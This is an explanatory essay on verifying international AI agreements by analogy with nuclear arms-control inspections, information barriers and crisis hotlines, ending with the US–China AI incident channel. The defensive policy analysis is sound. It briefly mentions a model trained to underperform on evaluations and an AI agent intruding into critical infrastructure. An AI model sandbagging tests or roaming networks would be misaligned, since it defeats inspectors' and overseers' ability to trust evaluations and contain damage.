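An inspector who wants to check a secret object needs a machine to measure it. The host fears that a machine brought by the inspector will record the secret, and the inspector fears that one supplied by the host will give false readings. AI models raise the same fears. A laptop connected to a cluster to compute a model's hash could copy the weights if the inspector brought it, or display the hash of some other model if the host supplied it.

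Arms-control specialists use "certification" for the host's check that the machine can't leak secrets or endanger the site, and "authentication" for the inspector's check that it really measures the object and reports the true result.

### How an information barrier works

The radiation from a warhead can reveal how much plutonium it contains and how that plutonium is arranged, which are design secrets. An information barrier hides the readings and shows the inspector only the answers to agreed questions.

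1. The parties choose a few yes-or-no questions. Does the container hold plutonium? Is the plutonium of weapons grade? Is there more than a certain mass of it?
2. They test the machine on unclassified radioactive sources that should produce a yes and a no.
3. The host's staff bring the closed container to the machine, and detectors record the radiation.
4. A computer in a shielded box compares the readings with the agreed thresholds and turns on a green or a red light. The shielding is there to block covert channels.
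5. The machine erases the readings. If anyone opens the box during the measurement, a switch cuts the power.
6. The parties repeat the test on the unclassified sources.

Even a single light can leak secrets if the inspector may keep changing the threshold it tests. Suppose the plutonium weighs between 0 and 8 kilograms. An inspector who halves the range with each measurement would know the mass to within 8 grams after ten measurements. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds and the number of measurements in advance.

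### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. They wanted the IAEA to be able to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in its classified shape, so that neither country could secretly put it back into a warhead.

The measurements worked. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists used an information barrier on a real weapon component in front of Russian visitors, who saw only the lights. Russian scientists at Sarov, a closed nuclear city, later built their own barrier and showed it to American colleagues in 2009.

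By then the initiative had been over for seven years. The three parties had declared their task complete in 2002, with most of a model agreement drafted. Neither country brought such an agreement into force, and the IAEA never used the equipment for a real inspection.

### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it make them, so Britain had a real reason to keep secrets from Norway.

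In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, Britain and Norway swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium so that nobody could learn a real secret by accident. The inspectors followed the mock weapon through its dismantlement, using seals, photographs and a simple information barrier that the two countries had designed together. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, Norwegian inspectors practised working inside a guarded site where the hosts restricted what they could see.

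The teams showed that a country without nuclear weapons can take part in such inspections, and that designing the machine jointly helps both sides understand it. But these were friendly countries with no reason to cheat, so the exercises provide little evidence of how the procedures would withstand a serious attempt. A chain of custody also shows only that today's container is the same one as last week's, not that it held a warhead to begin with.

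### The inspector can't examine the machine that mattered

Neither project solved authentication. The host's security staff want to be the last people to handle a machine before it goes near a warhead. Afterwards it may contain traces of secret information, so the inspectors can't take it home and open it, and have to trust it even though the host controlled it during the most important hours.

Random choice helps the inspector guard against rigged machines. Suppose the host builds ten supposedly identical machines, the inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead, and the inspector's experts take the other nine apart. If the host rigged one machine, the inspector has only a 10% chance of picking it. If the host rigged all ten, the experts will find out, unless the change is too subtle for them to detect. A seal must also protect the chosen machine until the measurement, and seals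 have a poor record.

Simple parts are easier to check. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype detector for warhead inspections around a type of processor from the 1970s, reasoning that nobody could have planted a backdoor for such inspections in a chip that old. This type of processor is too slow for AI models. If it could hash a kilobyte per second, it would take 63 years to hash 2 TB of weights, and running the model on it would be impractical.

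A machine that can run a large model needs modern accelerators, each with tens of billions of transistors, and most of the best ones come from American companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

### Committing to a model before the inspection

Proposals for AI inspections usually start with a commitment, in which the holder computes a hash of the weights at agreed times and gives it to the inspector. The hash fits on a card, reveals nothing useful about the weights, and lets the inspector detect if the holder later substitutes another model.

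A hash alone does not protect a secret that has few possible values. If an evaluation has 1,000 possible scores, an inspector who receives the hash of the score can hash all 1,000 and see which one matches. The holder should therefore add a long random number to the score before hashing it, and reveal both later.

A commitment doesn't show that the holder uses the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the evaluation under confidential computing and checking that the code and weights are the same as in training or deployment. They warn that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The $1,000 attack on Intel machines has since strengthened that warning.

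The holder can also keep a log for later checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device where a data centre connects to the outside world. Taps on the line capture everything that enters or leaves, so that the operator can later show an inspector that the computers did no undeclared work. The design is schematic, and its main attraction is that it doesn't require a processor that both sides trust.

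Recording all traffic on a 10 Gbit/s connection in constant use would require about 39 petabytes of storage a year in each direction, or nearly 2,000 drives of 20 TB each. If outbound bandwidth were limited to 0.5 Mbit/s, a year of outgoing traffic would fit on one 2 TB drive.

A network gateway can't record a drive that someone carries out the door, so a cheating state could hand-carry data to avoid the inspector's log. Inspectors would also have to search people and equipment at the exits, and a phone-sized drive is much easier to hide than a rack of accelerators.

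### Re-running a sample on an isolated cluster

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check the computing work itself. The holder declares what its computers did, and the inspector has some of that work repeated in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. For a training run, the procedure might be as follows.

1. The holder divides the run into 1,000 segments, saves a checkpoint (a complete copy of the training state) after each one, and gives the inspector the hashes.
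2. The inspector then picks 100 segments at random.
3. The holder sends the code, the data and the starting checkpoint for each of these to the isolated cluster, on drives or through an inward data diode.
4. The cluster repeats the segment, compares the result with the next checkpoint, and reports only whether they match.
5. Both sides watch as staff destroy the drives and wipe the cluster.

The cluster is in effect a building-sized information barrier. If the holder falsified 10 of the 1,000 segments, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one falsified segment. If the holder falsified 100, checking 44 gives a 99% chance. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect large falsifications than small ones, which is acceptable if only a large undeclared training run would matter.

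Repeating 100 segments takes a tenth of the original computing, so a cluster a tenth the size would be busy for as long as the original run. Checkpoints are also larger than finished weights because they include extra numbers that training software keeps for each weight. At 14 TB per checkpoint, the 100 starting points would fill 70 drives of 20 TB, and the holder would have to store 700 drives' worth in case the inspector asked for them. Each checkpoint contains a copy of the model, so storing them creates up to 1,000 more copies that could be stolen.

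Accelerators also add numbers in varying order and round the results, so two honest runs can differ slightly and produce completely different hashes. The parties can force the software to work in a fixed order, which slows it down, or accept small differences between runs, which leaves some room for cheating.

Re-running declared work can't reveal undeclared work, so inspectors also need to account for how every chip's time was used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days. If the holder can prove what it did with 97% of them, 720,000 are unaccounted for, equal to 300 chips running for the full 100 days. Whether that is enough for a violation depends on the limit in the agreement and on algorithms, because better algorithms let a cheater do more with the same hours.

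### Monitoring the data centre instead

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. Five need none: satellite images, whistleblowers, and data on electricity, customs and finance. Three need permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and two rely on chips that report their location or activity.

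All ten are meant to detect unauthorised data centres or training runs, not copies of weights. The paper describes how a state could evade each of the first five, for example by hiding a data centre underground or inside a power plant, or by buying chips through shell companies. It recommends combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. This works only if the gaps are different, and a state that can hide a building from satellites may also be good at keeping its employees quiet. Regular interviews with staff, which the paper suggests for places where a government might block whistleblowers, seem more promising than waiting for someone to come forward.

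Scher and Thiergart assess how close such methods are to being usable. They call their estimates rough and assume that governments badly want an agreement to work.

| Method | Their judgement in 2024 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately | Access to the data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent | – |
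| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | Probably feasible with minor changes to existing technology | Physical access and monitoring |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | One version could be designed and tested in under two years | Protection against tampering |
| Chips that report their location | Likely to need better chip security | An attacker who extracts the chip's key can fake the location |
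| Evaluation under confidential computing | Minimal versions available soon | Chips may not withstand a state, and evaluations are immature |
| Re-running work on a trusted cluster | "A tall order" | Computers that both sides trust |

The methods that need the least new technology require giving inspectors the most access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace a missing technical solution, so a government that doesn't want inspectors on site has a reason to pay for better equipment. They say the vast majority of the approaches in their report need years of research and development before they can be used.

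The bandwidth limit is unusual because it serves both sides. The proposal's example is 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside, enough for text answers but not for joint training. This is close to the weight enclave in the SL5 draft, which Thiergart also helped write. Because the limit slows a theft of the weights as much as a full-sized training update, the host would want it for its own protection. Compression makes the limit less effective against both, and training methods that exchange updates less often make it less effective against joint training.

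There is no public record of two rival states testing any of this on AI systems. A trial like the one between Britain and Norway would be fairly cheap. Two friendly governments could use a freely downloadable model in place of the secret one, as Britain and Norway used cobalt in place of plutonium in 2009, and assign one team to cheat. Wasil and colleagues recommend such adversarial exercises, which would at least show whether the procedures work in a real server room.

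### A copy leaves nothing missing

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by counting and weighing what is in a store. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state needs for a bomb, and removing that much makes the store lighter. A thief who copies model weights leaves every drive in place, as John Walker did with the key lists he copied, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

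Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a warhead know that one fewer exists, but when they watch it wipe a drive of model weights, nobody can show that the drive held the last copy. An agreement to limit the number of copies is therefore close to unverifiable once the weights have left a monitored building.

Chips are more like plutonium than model weights are, because a chip can only be in one place. That is why so many AI proposals call for tracking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments locate and begin monitoring every cluster equivalent to more than 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the tenth day. International inspectors would accompany all major chip transfers. Escorting chips makes sense because inspectors can count them at both ends. Inspectors escorting a drive of weights can prevent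 a robbery, but they can't tell whether somebody copied the drive before it left.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. The scheme has to start before anyone copies the weights elsewhere, so it suits a future model better than one whose weights have already passed through several offices and cloud services.

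AI models are easier to identify than warheads, because a hash identifies a model exactly, whereas no measurement behind an information barrier proves that a container holds a particular warhead. But an inspector who knows which model it is still doesn't know whether it is dangerous. Its developer might have trained it to perform badly in tests, a problem that inspectors of plutonium don't face. Scher and Thiergart think many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify until the science of evaluation improves.

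### Thirty-eight years of nuclear notices

Governments that can't inspect each other can still exchange warnings. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began work in Washington and Moscow the next year. Their staff exchange written notices in fixed formats at any hour over a dedicated direct link. Most notices are routine, such as announcements of missile tests at least 24 hours ahead.

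Under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, nearly six a day. This gave staff far more practice than any hotline used only in a crisis, so they knew the equipment worked and could recognise an unusual message. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending most of these notices. The link stayed open, and Russia said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

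In 2013 the two governments extended the channel to cyber incidents, the nearest equivalent to AI incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the US election.

A channel is useful only if the other party answers. For example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

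### The US–China channel for AI incidents

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese and US officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

The first AI dialogue between China and the US took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' statements match closely and don't define an incident,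 though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. According to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, the answer matters because it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

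A government can use the channel to report an incident only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably to assign technical staff. Under the American state laws described earlier, reports go to state agencies, not to a federal office that can contact Beijing directly. In the Medicare case, a government hotline would not have helped until OpenAI reported the breach.

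A direct electronic link is the only practical route for the first warning, because a flight between Washington and Beijing takes most of a day and an agent loose on a network can do a lot of damage in that time. The link should be strictly out of band, sharing no computers with the systems that the agent may have entered. Couriers could bring the larger logs later. The sender can include a hash of the logs with the first warning, which would prove that nobody rewrote them afterwards, though not that they were complete.

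Proposals for the channel disagree about how binding it should be. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary arrangement that has no enforceable commitments and is used regularly between emergencies. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for rules on what to report, how quickly, which details to share, and what happens if a side fails to report.

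The voluntary version seems the better one to start with. One government can rarely prove that the other concealed an incident, so penalties would be hard to apply fairly, and at Los Alamos the fear of punishment discouraged people from reporting. Logogram would send clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state through other channels, but nobody may know whether a state is responsible in the first hours, when a message could do the most good. The staff should therefore accept reports of any serious incident and determine the cause later.

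The specialists agree most on the need for regular use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take a US–China agreement on military safety at sea as their model, and conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled meetings under that agreement in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

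Progress between the US and China since September has been mostly verbal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentioned this.

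The governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. As of early December there seems to be no public account of that meeting or announcement that the channel is working. Relations have meanwhile worsened. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes a dispute over a US warning to companies in China, as well as new US limits on Chinese firms renting advanced chips abroad. Because the AI talks run under the trade mechanism, a trade dispute could stall them. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.
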